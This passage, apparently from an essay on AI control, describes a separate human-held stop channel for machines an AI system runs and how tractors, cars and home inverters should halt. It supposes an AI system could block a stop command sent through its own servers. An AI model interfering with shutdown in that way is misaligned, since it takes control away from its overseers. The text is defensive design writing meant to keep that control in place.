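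That command would be of little use if it had to pass through servers that the same AI system controlled. A separate channel with its own keys, controlled by people, would be safer. It should be able to stop machines but not start, steer or reprogram them. Anyone who broke into it could still stop the whole fleet, so it would need the same protection as the update system.

How to halt safely also depends on the machine. A tractor can stop in the field, but a car on a motorway should pull over first. Home inverters should usually keep running on their last approved settings, because the grid may collapse if they all stop at once.
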